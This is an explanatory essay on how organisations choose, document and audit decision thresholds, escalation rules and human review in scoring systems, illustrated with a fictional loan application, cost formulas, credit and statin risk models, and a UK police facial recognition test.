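# Recording decision thresholds, escalation rules and human review in high-stakes algorithmic systems

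## Thresholds, escalation rules, reviewer actions and the records kept of them

Banks, police forces, benefit offices, hospitals and payment companies use software to sort large numbers of people or events. The software gives each case a numerical *score*, such as the estimated probability that a borrower will default or the similarity between two photographs of a face. Someone has to choose the score that leads to a refusal, an alert or an investigation, decide which cases a person should review before the organisation acts, and tell that reviewer what they may change. A careful organisation writes these choices down in advance and records how each outcome was reached.

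Records of thresholds, escalation rules and reviewer actions exist largely for outsiders. Regulators, courts and refused applicants tend to want to know which rule applied to a decision months after it was made, when the settings and some of the staff have changed. Lending provides useful vocabulary because banks have scored applicants for decades and have names for most parts of the process.

### One loan application

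In this imaginary example, Anna applies online to a lender for a loan of €15,000 on the morning of 12 March. The numbers are fictional, but the parts of the process are standard. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter from the examiners' manual of the US agency that insures bank deposits, covers most of them (the text dates from March 2007).

The lender's model takes in Anna's income, debts and payment history and returns a score of 0.11, an estimated 11% chance that she will default. Before any of this, the lender had to specify which version of the model it would use and which data would feed it. At the time, the system should record the version, the data it received, the score and the hour. (A raw score often does no more than rank applicants against one another. As the FDIC explains, a lender has to calibrate it, that is, compare it with the defaults that really occurred,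 before 0.11 can mean 11 in 100.)

A *decision threshold* is the score at which the outcome of a case, or its handling, changes. This lender has two. The system automatically approves loans with scores below 0.10 and refuses those with scores of 0.20 or above. The lender should write down both numbers beforehand, along with how it treats a score that lands exactly on one of them. Under the FDIC's definition of a cut-off score, for example, the bank lends at or above the cut-off and refuses below it (on the FDIC's scale, higher scores are better). A bank may also keep different cut-offs for different populations, so it has to specify which product or group of customers each number applies to. In Anna's case, the system should record both the result and the thresholds it compared her score with.

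Cases with scores between the two thresholds fall in a *review band* and go to a person instead of being decided automatically. The FDIC mentions that some banks work this way. Anna's score of 0.11 is just inside the band.

An *escalation rule* determines what happens to her there. This is a written condition that sends a case to a person, or from one person to a more senior one, with a time limit and a default if nobody acts. This lender's rule sends every application in the band to an underwriter, with the system's proposal to approve it. If the underwriter has not decided within two working days, the case moves to a senior underwriter. If two more days pass without a decision, the lender refuses the loan. That last clause is easy to leave out, and without it nobody can tell later whether a person refused the loan on the fourth day or the time limit ran out. So the system should record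 which condition sent the case on, whose queue it reached and when, and whether a time limit ran out.

The underwriter is the *reviewer*, the person whose job is to check, confirm or change what the system proposes. He opens Anna's file on 13 March, finds that her payslips show less income than her application, and refuses the loan, which the system had proposed to approve. That is an *override*, a reviewer's decision that differs from the system's output. The lender should have set out beforehand who may review, what they must look at, how far their authority goes and whether they must give reasons. At the time of the review, it needs to record who he was, when he opened and closed the file, what the system had proposed, what he decided and why. It should also keep a copy of the refusal letter sent that afternoon, which is the outcome.

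Human involvement can affect which legal rules apply to a decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's data protection regulator, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision with significant effects, to which special rules apply. Human involvement exempts a decision from those rules only if it is meaningful. Among other things, the reviewer needs the authority to change the decision, enough training to understand the system's limits, and a chance to act before the decision reaches the applicant. The ICO also says the organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

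Such a record may not show whether the reviewer checked the system's output. People tend to accept output without checking it enough, which is known as *automation bias*, and an underwriter who confirms forty proposals without reading them can leave the same forty entries as one who read them all. Overrides are no more reliable as evidence of careful review. The independent researcher Solozobov (2026) acknowledges in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that the trace of a decision cannot by itself distinguish a substantive override from a ceremonial one.

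The EU AI Act, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended in July 2026, gives duties to both providers and deployers. A *provider* develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority. If Anna's lender bought its model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. One firm may then hold the details of the score while the other holds the reasons for the threshold.

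### The two error rates

A threshold can produce two kinds of error. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 900 would repay and 100 would default, and that an applicant is flagged if the system does not approve her automatically. If the threshold of 0.10 flags 180 of the 900 who would repay, the *false positive rate*, the share flagged among cases that should not be, is 180/900, or 20%. If it fails to flag 30 of the 100 who would default, the *false negative rate*, the share not flagged among cases that should be, is 30/100, or 30%. The two rates have different denominators, so one cannot add them or calculate one from the other. Raising the threshold to 0.12 would approve more applicants of both kinds automatically, which lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate.

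A lender never observes both rates in full. It sees whether the borrowers it approves repay or default, but it can't tell which of the applicants it refuses would have repaid. In fraud detection, the errors that go unseen are usually missed frauds. Solozobov points out that a correctly flagged payment generates a case file and a review, while a missed fraud leaves an entry that looks just like an honest payment. Wrongly flagged customers leave a record of the error only where they have some way to appeal.

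### Specification, log and decision record

Anna's case involves three kinds of material that people often confuse. The *specification* is the document or configuration that states in advance which thresholds, escalation rules and review duties apply. The *log* is the set of time-ordered entries a system makes about events while it runs. The *decision record* is everything kept about one case that lets an outsider reconstruct how its outcome came about.

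*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes records *about* a system, which cover what should happen, from records *from* it, which cover what does happen. It also separates material that a machine captures automatically from material that a person has to supply. The machine captures Anna's score, but the underwriter has to supply the reason for refusing her, so her decision record needs both kinds of material.

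An organisation can have any one of the three without the others. Suppose the lender's credit policy states both thresholds and the four-day limit, but its system keeps no entries. Anna can then find out how the lender should have handled her case, but she cannot find out what it actually did.

Or suppose it has only a log. The entry for 12 March records her application number, the score 0.11 and the word "referred", but not the threshold in force, so a reader cannot tell whether the system referred her correctly. Solozobov describes a similar case in which a payment scores 0.72, passes because the review threshold is 0.75, and later turns out to be fraudulent. To find out whether the model or the threshold was at fault, an investigator needs the score, the threshold, the path the case took through the rules, and the circumstances that informed the threshold.

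The investigator can sometimes estimate the threshold from the log. With enough entries from the same day, it must be above the highest score that the system approved automatically and no higher than the lowest score that it referred. This works only if one threshold applied to everyone and no other rule could refer a case. Even then, the log does not show who chose the threshold or why.

The proper remedy is a *configuration history*, the dated list of every threshold and rule that has been in force, with who changed it and why. The lender's might look like this:

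| In force from | Approve below | Refuse at or above | Changed by | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | 0.10 | 0.20 | Credit risk committee | New model version |
| 16 March | 0.12 | 0.20 | Head of credit risk | Review queue too long |

When Anna complains in June, a complaints officer who checks the live settings wrongly concludes that the system should have approved her without review. Her score was 0.11 and the live threshold is 0.12, but on 12 March the threshold was still 0.10. She might reasonably want to know that she would have got her loan if she had applied four days later.

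A decision record can also be useful without machine entries. Even if the lender has lost them all, a folder with Anna's application, the underwriter's note and the refusal letter may explain her case quite well. But the folder cannot prove that the rule existed before she applied, because someone could have written the explanation afterwards to fit the decision.

Perhaps the most common problem is that every part of a decision is recorded, but nobody can put the records together. The score is stored with the model, the threshold with the software that applies the rules, and the underwriter's note in a case-handling system. Solozobov describes this problem in systems that combine a model with rules, where separate subsystems log the model's part and the rules' part in different formats and keep them for different lengths of time. A companion paper, Solozobov's *Decision Trace Schema for Governance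 Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026), surveys more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and finds none that holds the whole decision.

The paper offers its own format, with fields for the inputs, the version of each rule, the model's output and its confidence, the final outcome, and the time. If a person stepped in, further fields record the original output, the new one, who made the change, in what role, for what reason and after how long. Another field holds a *hash* of the active configuration, a short fingerprint computed from the settings, which changes if any setting changes. The hash does not contain the number 0.10 and only lets someone check that a stored copy of the settings is the right one, so it is of little use unless the lender has kept the copy.

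Even this format does not guarantee an answer to Anna's question. It has three levels of detail, and every level requires the same ten fields. These include the outcome, the time and whether an override took place, but not the score or the fingerprint of the settings. Records of overrides must also give the reviewer's identity and reason. At the lightest level, the lender could therefore hold a valid record that shows who refused Anna and why, but not which threshold sent her case to that reviewer.

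### From explaining the model to recording the process

Two papers did much to develop the idea that outsiders need records of a whole decision process, not just access to the software. The first, *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), by a group of computer scientists and lawyers, disputed the view that publishing source code would make automated decisions accountable. It argued that with machine learning, the code exposes the method of learning but not the rule that the system learned. Even if an organisation publishes its full rule, people can still wonder whether it used that rule in their own case.

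Kroll and colleagues proposed *procedural regularity*, which means that an organisation should be able to prove that it made its decisions under an announced set of rules and applied them consistently. The same rule must govern every decision, and the organisation must fix and reliably record it before knowing whom it will affect. Anyone with the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce the decision, and if chance plays a part, no interested party may control it. Kroll and colleagues thought ordinary logs a poor basis for such proof, because a program logs only what its programmers chose to log, and anyone with access to a log can rewrite it. They also made clear that an organisation can follow a bad rule consistently, as when a lender applies a foolish threshold to every applicant.

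The test of reproducing a decision works well for the automated part of Anna's case. The same model run on the same data should return 0.11 again, and the same settings will send her to review again. But nobody can rerun the underwriter's review, so the only record of it is whatever he or the system around him recorded at the time.

In the second paper, *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) gave the human part equal weight. They started from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Judges usually ask whether the body reached its decision properly, rather than whether the decision was right. They check that the body considered what was relevant, ignored what was not, and left the decision to the person entitled to make it. Judges can often do this without an explanation of anyone's inner reasoning, and Cobbe, Lee and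 Singh saw no reason why a machine's inner workings should be the main thing to explain either. Problems often begin outside the model, in why somebody bought it or how staff use it.

Cobbe and colleagues called their alternative *reviewability*. An organisation keeps technical and organisational records when it commissions a system, builds its model, makes decisions with it and investigates those decisions afterwards, so that others can examine a single decision or the whole process. For the decision-making stage, they insist on records of what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedures. They also describe *unwitting opacity*, which occurs when the people running a system do not think to record something that will matter later. A threshold typed into a settings file seems especially likely to go unrecorded in this way.

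They argue that recording everything does not solve the problem, because it exposes a great deal of personal information and can overwhelm an investigator with material. They recommend that an organisation first work out who is likely to demand an account of its decisions, whether a regulator, a court or the person affected, and decide what to record on that basis.

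## How a decision threshold is chosen and written down

Anna's lender refuses any loan with a score of 0.20 or above. Somebody at the lender, not a model, had to choose that threshold by weighing the harm of refusing people who would have repaid against the harm of lending to people who will default.

### Putting a cost on each error

The textbook method gives each error a cost. Let p be the probability that an applicant will default, C_FP the cost of a wrongful refusal (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a wrongful approval (a false negative). Refusing is a mistake only if the applicant would have repaid, which has probability 1 − p, so a refusal costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. An approval costs p × C_FN on average. Refusal is the cheaper choice when

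(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so costs of 1 and 5 give the same threshold as €1,000 and €5,000. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version that includes the costs and gains of correct decisions.

Suppose another applicant, Ben, has a 20% chance of default, and the lender decides every case automatically.

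| Cost of wrongful refusal | Cost of wrongful approval | Threshold | Expected cost of refusing Ben | Expected cost of approving Ben | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.167 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Refused |
| 2 | 5 | 0.286 | 1.60 | 1.00 | Approved |

Ben, the model and his score are the same in both rows. In the second row the lender gives more weight to wrongful refusals, perhaps because it has started to count some of the harm to the applicant as well as its own lost interest income. How much of Ben's loss to count is a value judgement that data cannot settle, and the threshold includes that judgement even if nobody wrote it down.

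The formula can also be used to work out the relative costs a threshold implies. A lender that refuses applicants at a default risk of 0.20 behaves as if a default cost four times as much as a lost good customer (leaving aside human review, which adds a third option with its own cost). A threshold of 0.50 treats the two errors as equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that choosing the model or threshold that gets the most cases right does the same, which in criminal sentencing would equate wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer may kill, while a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction, and patients weigh these harms differently.

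Costs are easy to get wrong. The figures 1 and 5 come from a set of 1,000 German loan applications that researchers have used for practice since the 1990s, and Elkan showed that the cost table supplied with it is incoherent. The table sets the cost of refusing a good customer at 1 and of refusing a bad one at 0, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. If the bank lends to one good and one bad customer and refuses one of each, it earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, a net loss of 4. If it lends to four good customers instead, it gains 4. The two results differ by 8, but the table gives them total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

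The lender can correct this by counting the profit as a gain from approving a good customer instead of a loss from refusing one. The threshold stays at 0.167, so the mistake doesn't affect individual decisions. But it would mislead the lender if it used the table to compare its results on two different sets of applicants.

Costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, the bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves an honest one. Refusing a payment costs the bank $20 if the payment is honest and gains it $20 if the payment is fraudulent. Under those assumptions, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 0.155, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 0.038, so it can be sensible to refuse a large payment that is very probably honest. Because the threshold depends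 on the amount, the specification for such a system has to state the formula, and the decision record has to include the amount.

### Error targets, queues, defaults and outside limits

Organisations often cannot or will not put a price on a wrongful refusal, and set their thresholds in other ways.

Some organisations start from a target error rate. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), guidance for British police on live facial recognition, suggests that false alerts should not exceed 0.1% of the people who pass the camera, and leaves the responsible senior officer to decide how many are acceptable. This rate counts everyone who passes, including people on the watchlist. Including them makes almost no difference in a crowd, but at Anna's lender the 180 wrongly flagged applicants would make a rate of 18% on this definition instead of the usual 20%, so the lender would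 meet a 19% target only on this definition.

Other organisations start from the number of cases that their staff or facilities can handle, as U.S. Bank did with its money-laundering alerts. Flores and Schiff's group give the example of intensive care beds. If a hospital has ten free beds and fills them in order of score, the tenth-highest score is the threshold. That threshold changes from day to day, so a patient's outcome depends partly on who else is ill. The specification can state the rule in advance but not the number, so the system has to log the cut-off and the number of places each time. Capacity can also affect a threshold that looks fixed. Anna's lender raised its approval threshold from 0.10 to 0.12 because the review queue was too long, a reason unrelated to the cost of a default.

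A threshold may also be the software's default. scikit-learn, a widely used free machine-learning library, applies a threshold of 0.5 to a model's probabilities unless somebody changes it. The library's guide, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, compares this default with a tuned threshold on the German loan data. With error costs of 1 and 5, the default produced a total cost of 232 on the test applicants. A search for the threshold with the lowest cost gave 0.02, which reduced the total to 134.

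With a calibrated model, the formula would have given a threshold of 0.167 without a search. Repeating the search on the model's training data gave 0.28, which the guide attributes to overfitting, because the model had already seen those applicants and so made unrealistically few errors on them. The same costs and data thus led to 0.02 or 0.28, depending on the method, and a note in the file that reads "threshold minimises expected cost" could describe either.

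Finally, a law, a guideline or a business partner may impose a limit. Fannie Mae, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from US lenders, long required a minimum credit score of 620. It dropped the requirement from 16 November 2025 for loans assessed through its own underwriting software, as National Mortgage News reported in *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update*. For those loans, it now relies on the software's wider assessment of risk. A lender that had copied 620 into its own settings without recording where the number came from could well keep refusing people because of it after Fannie Mae dropped the requirement.

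### Separate thresholds for different groups

A bank can set different cut-offs for car loans and mortgages without much controversy. Separate cut-offs for men and women, or for ethnic groups, are more controversial, although there is a respectable argument for them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with a calibrated score and two groups. The base rate, meaning the share of people who are positive, is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. With a common threshold of 0.50, the false positive rate is 26.7% in group A and 9.3% in group B, so a person who should not be flagged is almost three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The false negative rate is higher in group B, at 52.6% compared with 28.2% in group A. If group B gets its own threshold of 0.30, its error rates come close to those of group A, at 26.9% for false positives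 and 26.6% for false negatives.

A person with a score of 0.40 is now flagged in group B but not in group A. The share of flags in group B that are correct also falls, from 68.5% at the common threshold to roughly 54% on these figures. Unless the base rates are equal or the classifier is perfect, no choice of thresholds can give the two groups the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and the same share of correct flags.

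Which error rate to equalise between groups depends on what the flag leads to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes group-specific thresholds mainly as a way to equalise error rates between groups. Fairness between individuals is a different aim, and anyone who thinks two people with the same score deserve the same treatment will object to group-specific thresholds.

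*Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested corrections that an institution can make to a student early warning system when the vendor controls the model. It found that a single threshold could not equalise outcomes between groups with different base rates. Another correction changed borderline results in favour of a "deprived" group, which the method defined as the smallest group. It therefore favoured international students, who already had better results than domestic students. For students of unknown gender, it raised the share wrongly marked as doing well from 29% to 42%, so the system missed more struggling students. An organisation that uses group-specific rules has to record in the specification how it chose the groups and which outcome it counts as favourable.

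The law may forbid setting different thresholds for different groups. In the 1980s, US employment offices adjusted job-referral test scores within racial groups, and a committee of the National Academies recommended that score adjustments, possibly of this kind, continue to play a role. Congress took the opposite view in 1991, and the U.S. Code (2011) makes it unlawful to adjust employment test scores, or to "use different cutoff scores", on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

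A single threshold that hits one group harder than another can give rise to a claim of *disparate impact*. In US consumer credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the provisions that supported such claims from its Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules, effective 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Orrick (*CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions*, 2026). Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, thinks it unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau's reading of the Act (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026). Under that reading, a lender with one threshold now has less reason to measure its effects by group. Setting separate thresholds by race or sex would still mean treating applicants differently on purpose, which the Act prohibits.

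EU law leaves more room for group-specific thresholds, though how much is uncertain. The nearest case law concerns quotas in employment. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares such thresholds with the quotas in *Kalanke* and *Marschall*, where the EU's Court of Justice accepted flexible preferences and rejected automatic ones. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) adds that preferred candidates must be otherwise similarly situated. A threshold that applies to everyone in a group without assessing individuals seems rather close to the automatic preferences the Court rejected.

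*Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), however, argues that an organisation must be able to correct scores where the original procedure would discriminate unlawfully, for instance because the training data were biased. Otherwise the limits on positive action would force the organisation to break the basic ban on discrimination. Where the original procedure was lawful, the paper treats such corrections as more doubtful, and changes to the data or the model as easier to justify than adjustments to the results. The legal position of a group-specific threshold may therefore depend on why the organisation introduced it, so the organisation will want a record of that reason made before any dispute.

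### Why 0.60 does not keep its meaning

The cost formula works only if the score is calibrated, so that the predicted outcome occurs in 60 of every 100 cases scored 0.60. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that a fixed cost threshold no longer guarantees the expected error rates when scores are badly calibrated. A calibrated score can also become miscalibrated over time.

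A change in the base rate is enough to make an existing threshold wrong. Elkan worked out how a predicted probability should change when the base rate changes but the people who default, and those who repay, otherwise look the same as before. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old base-rate odds. Suppose a lender built its model when 20% of applicants defaulted, and the rate has since fallen to 10%. A score of 0.60 means odds of 1.5. The base-rate odds have fallen from 0.25 to 0.111, so the new odds are 1.5 × 0.111 / 0.25 = 0.667, a probability of 0.40. To keep refusing only applicants with at least a 60% chance of default, the lender would have to raise its threshold from 0.60 to about 0.77.

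The gap between a model's scores and the real probabilities can be far larger when developers deliberately changed the mix of training cases. Fraud is so rare that the training data may contain too few examples, and developers often respond by training the model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments. The card data in scikit-learn's guide contain 492 frauds among 284,807 payments. If a model trained on an equal mix gives one of those payments an uncorrected score of 0.60, the real probability of fraud is about 0.26%. The model may still rank payments very well, but reading 0.60 as a 60% probability overstates the risk by a factor of more than 200.

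Elkan's correction assumes that only the base rate has changed. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) considers this reasonable in many medical settings, where a disease produces the symptoms and only its prevalence varies between places. The assumption is less obviously reasonable for loans, because a recession changes people's circumstances before it changes how many default. The paper also notes that a model used with one threshold needs to be calibrated only around that threshold. If the base rate might change, the model needs to be calibrated over the whole range where the right threshold could fall, and the lender should test that range.

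Replacing a model can change who meets a threshold, even if neither the threshold nor the people being assessed have changed. American doctors decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol, partly by a patient's estimated risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. For years they estimated it with the Pooled Cohort Equations and often used a threshold of 7.5%. A newer model, PREVENT, gives much lower estimates. Among 50,123 patients at Vanderbilt clinics, the mean estimated risk was 7.5% under the old model and 3.6% under the new one, according to *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*. The number of patients not yet on statins who qualified for them fell by 78.2%. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, cite a projection that using PREVENT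 with the old 7.5% threshold would have made about 14.3 million US adults ineligible.

The March 2026 guideline therefore changed the thresholds along with the model. Its risk categories now begin at 3%, 5% and 10% (White, 2026, *Updated Guidelines on the Management of Dyslipidemia*). The new model at 3% selects about as many adults as the old one did at 5%, according to the summary in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026).

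*Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* compared the old and new risk models, each with its own thresholds, on 6,098 people. Switching to the new model and its thresholds moved 16.4% of them to a lower risk category and 13.1% to a higher one. An organisation that resets a threshold to keep its totals steady can still change the outcome for more than a quarter of the people it scores.

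It is also unclear whether PREVENT, the newer model, is better calibrated than PCE for deciding whether to start a statin. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that PCE overestimated risk in the population as a whole but came close for people who were not taking statins, whose risk PREVENT underestimated. Those are arguably the people who matter for this decision, so any claim that a model is calibrated needs to name the population.

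Two models in use at the same time can also appear to share one scale. Fannie Mae charges lenders fees that depend on the borrower's credit score, and since September 2026 any approved lender has been able to use either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0. In Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026), the score range for each fee is 20 points higher for VantageScore than for FICO. On a typical long-term home purchase loan for 80% of the home's value, the fee at a score of 760 is 0.625% under FICO and 0.875% under VantageScore, a difference of $750 on a $300,000 loan.

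This complication is common. According to Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*, 37% of the conventional applications created in its underwriting software that month included a VantageScore. Fannie Mae's *VantageScore® 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) requires lenders to use one model for all borrowers on a loan, keep the credit report, and attach the code 067 to any loan that used VantageScore. A later reader can use the code to tell whether a 760 was a VantageScore. FICO, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that any fixed conversion between the scales is likely to be unreliable over time. If FICO is right, the 20 points will need revision too.

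### What a specification has to contain

A settings file that lists only "0.10" leaves all of this out. The table gives a fuller specification, with invented details, of the approval threshold that applied to Anna.

| Field | Entry at Anna's lender | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Approve automatically below 0.10; review at exactly 0.10 | Two programs treat a score of exactly 0.10 differently |
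| Score scale | Calibrated probability of default within 12 months; higher is worse | Someone compares 0.10 with the model's raw output |
| Model version | 4.2 | A retrained model inherits a threshold that nobody tested with it |
| Population | Online applicants for personal loans up to €25,000 | Staff use it for small businesses, whose scores mean something else |
| Test evidence | 1,000 past loans: false positive rate 20%, false negative rate 30% | Nobody can tell whether today's errors are normal |
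| Rationale | Assumed costs, alternatives considered, expected size of the review queue | A deliberate choice looks the same as a software default |
| Approver | Credit risk committee, 28 January | Nobody has to answer for the cost judgement |
| Start and end | 3 February to 15 March | A complaints officer applies June's threshold to a case from March |
| Who may change it | The committee; the head of credit risk by up to 0.02 | An analyst can shorten the queue by editing a file |

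Organisations probably leave the rationale field empty more often than any other, but a court may ask for it. A U.S. District Court found an entry test for state troopers valid and reliable, but the employer lost on its cutoff scores because it could not show that they measured the minimum qualifications needed to do the job. Evidence that a score predicts well therefore does not justify the threshold an organisation chooses. A useful rationale would include the effects that a slightly higher and a slightly lower threshold would have had, and the organisation's reasons for rejecting them. New York already requires banks to document the thresholds in their transaction monitoring.

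The lender should record which cases it used for testing, what period they came from, and whether the model had trained on them, since the last of these alone accounted for the difference between 0.02 and 0.28 on the German data. It should also record that its 1,000 past loans include no refused applicants, so the error rates may be too optimistic for new applicants.

An organisation has to keep its old specifications as well as a list of what changed. Fannie Mae's fee matrix has a date on every page and replaces all earlier versions. It ends with a log of changes since January 2023, with the letter or announcement behind each one, if any. But Fannie Mae warns that the log covers only major changes and that nobody should rely on it for actual fees. According to an entry from May 2023, Fannie Mae deleted the link to the version in force until the start of that month. A reader who wants to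 check a fee from April 2023 can learn from the log that an older matrix existed, but has to find it somewhere else.

The fields also depend on one another. When the lender replaces version 4.2 of its model, the test evidence no longer applies, and neither does the committee's approval, because the committee approved a threshold of 0.10 on the old model's scale. The lender's software can check the model version against the specification before it scores anyone, and send every application to a person if the two do not match.

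## Why it matters which threshold produced a decision

When Anna complained in June, the officer checked the wrong threshold and so came to the wrong conclusion about her loan. That mistake affected one customer, but the same gap in the records does more damage when a system handles hundreds of thousands of cases a year and nobody outside the organisation knows its threshold.

One reason to record thresholds is that error rates hold only at the threshold the tester used, so a regulator can learn little from a supplier's claim of 99% accuracy if the customer uses a different one. Another is that particular people choose the threshold, and others can ask them to justify that choice only if they know about it.

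To find out what caused an error, an investigator needs to know which threshold was in force. Suppose a system wrongly flags a man as a match with a score of 0.78, and a reviewer confirms the match. If the threshold was 0.80, the system should not have flagged him, and the software probably has a bug. If someone had lowered the threshold to 0.75 without approval, that person is at fault. If 0.75 was the approved threshold, the system worked as intended, and the investigator has to ask why the model scored him so high, whether 0.75 was a sensible choice, and why the reviewer confirmed the match.

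Knowing which threshold produced a decision also helps to find other people affected in the same way. If somebody lowered the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 by mistake on 3 May, the people affected are those who scored between the two numbers from that day on. Anyone judging whether a deliberate change was justified has to look at the same range of scores, because the change directly affects no one else.

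### The test of the Police National Database

British police use *retrospective facial recognition* to identify people in CCTV stills, phone footage and other existing images. The software compares a submitted photo with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database and returns a list of the most similar ones. A threshold can shorten this list by leaving out every photo with a similarity score below it. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, procured Cognitec's software for this purpose.

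In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, reports a test it carried out for the Home Office. The testers used photos of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and about 180,000 real custody photos. In 3,513 searches, the database held another photo of the volunteer, so the testers could see how often the software found it. In another 3,914 searches, the database held none, so any face the software returned was a false match.

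The table shows how often the software found the right person and how often it returned a false match when the right person was not in the database.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all searches | White people | Asian people | Black people | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
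| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

With no threshold, the software put the right photo first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it also returns a list when the right person is not in the database, and every face on that list is wrong.

At a threshold of 0.90 this software makes no false matches, but at 0.70 it makes a false match in almost a third of searches for people who are not in the database. An official could truthfully cite either result without mentioning the threshold.

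The size of the bias depends on the threshold too. At 0.80, the software returned a false match about 99 times as often for Black women as for white women. At 0.70 the ratio is below 5, although the gap has widened from about 10 percentage points to 57. (The ratio of 99 is also imprecise, because the rate for white women was only 0.1%, with a standard error of the same size.)

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false matches but creates a different inequality. At that threshold, the software found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. At 0.80, the main disadvantage for Black people is a greater risk of mistakenly appearing on a list of possible suspects. At 0.90, the software is more likely to miss a Black person who is in the database, which could matter to the victim of a crime or the family of a missing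 person. Someone other than the laboratory that measures these effects has to decide which is worse.

The results may not carry over to real searches, even at the same threshold. Most test photos were good quality, and the National Physical Laboratory notes that police may have to adjust the threshold for images of different quality. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database. Each extra photo is another chance of a false match, so the real false match rates are probably higher.

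The mix of people police search for can matter more than bias in the software. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the falsely matched people at the top of the list. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest figures, their share fell to 9%. To interpret an error rate, a reader therefore needs a record of the threshold, but also needs to know what kinds of images police submitted and whom they were looking for.

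### The order of 2024 and its reversal

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier review by the laboratory. Wilding and Boffey describe what followed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, drawing partly on internal police documents. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that would greatly reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the council reversed its order the following month.

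According to the documents, the higher threshold reduced the effects of bias by race, age and gender but also had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave results of limited benefit. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test reports around 25,000 searches a month. At that rate, the change would have cut the number of searches with a possible match from 14,000 a month to 3,500.

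It is hard to know whether the reversal was justified, because these figures count possible matches, not correct ones. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 of every 100 correct matches, whereas the police lost three quarters of their results. Most of those lost results may have been false matches, which the higher threshold was meant to remove. Or blurred CCTV images may get lower scores than the laboratory's photos, so that the higher threshold removed many correct matches too. The police complaints are consistent with either explanation.

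The police could have investigated this with a sample of searches. For each search, they would have listed the faces that the lower threshold returned and the higher one left out, and later recorded how many were the right person. They would have needed a record of both thresholds, the scores and the results of the investigations. The people deciding would still have had to judge how many wrong suspects are acceptable for each right one, but they would have had an estimate of the actual ratio among the extra faces.

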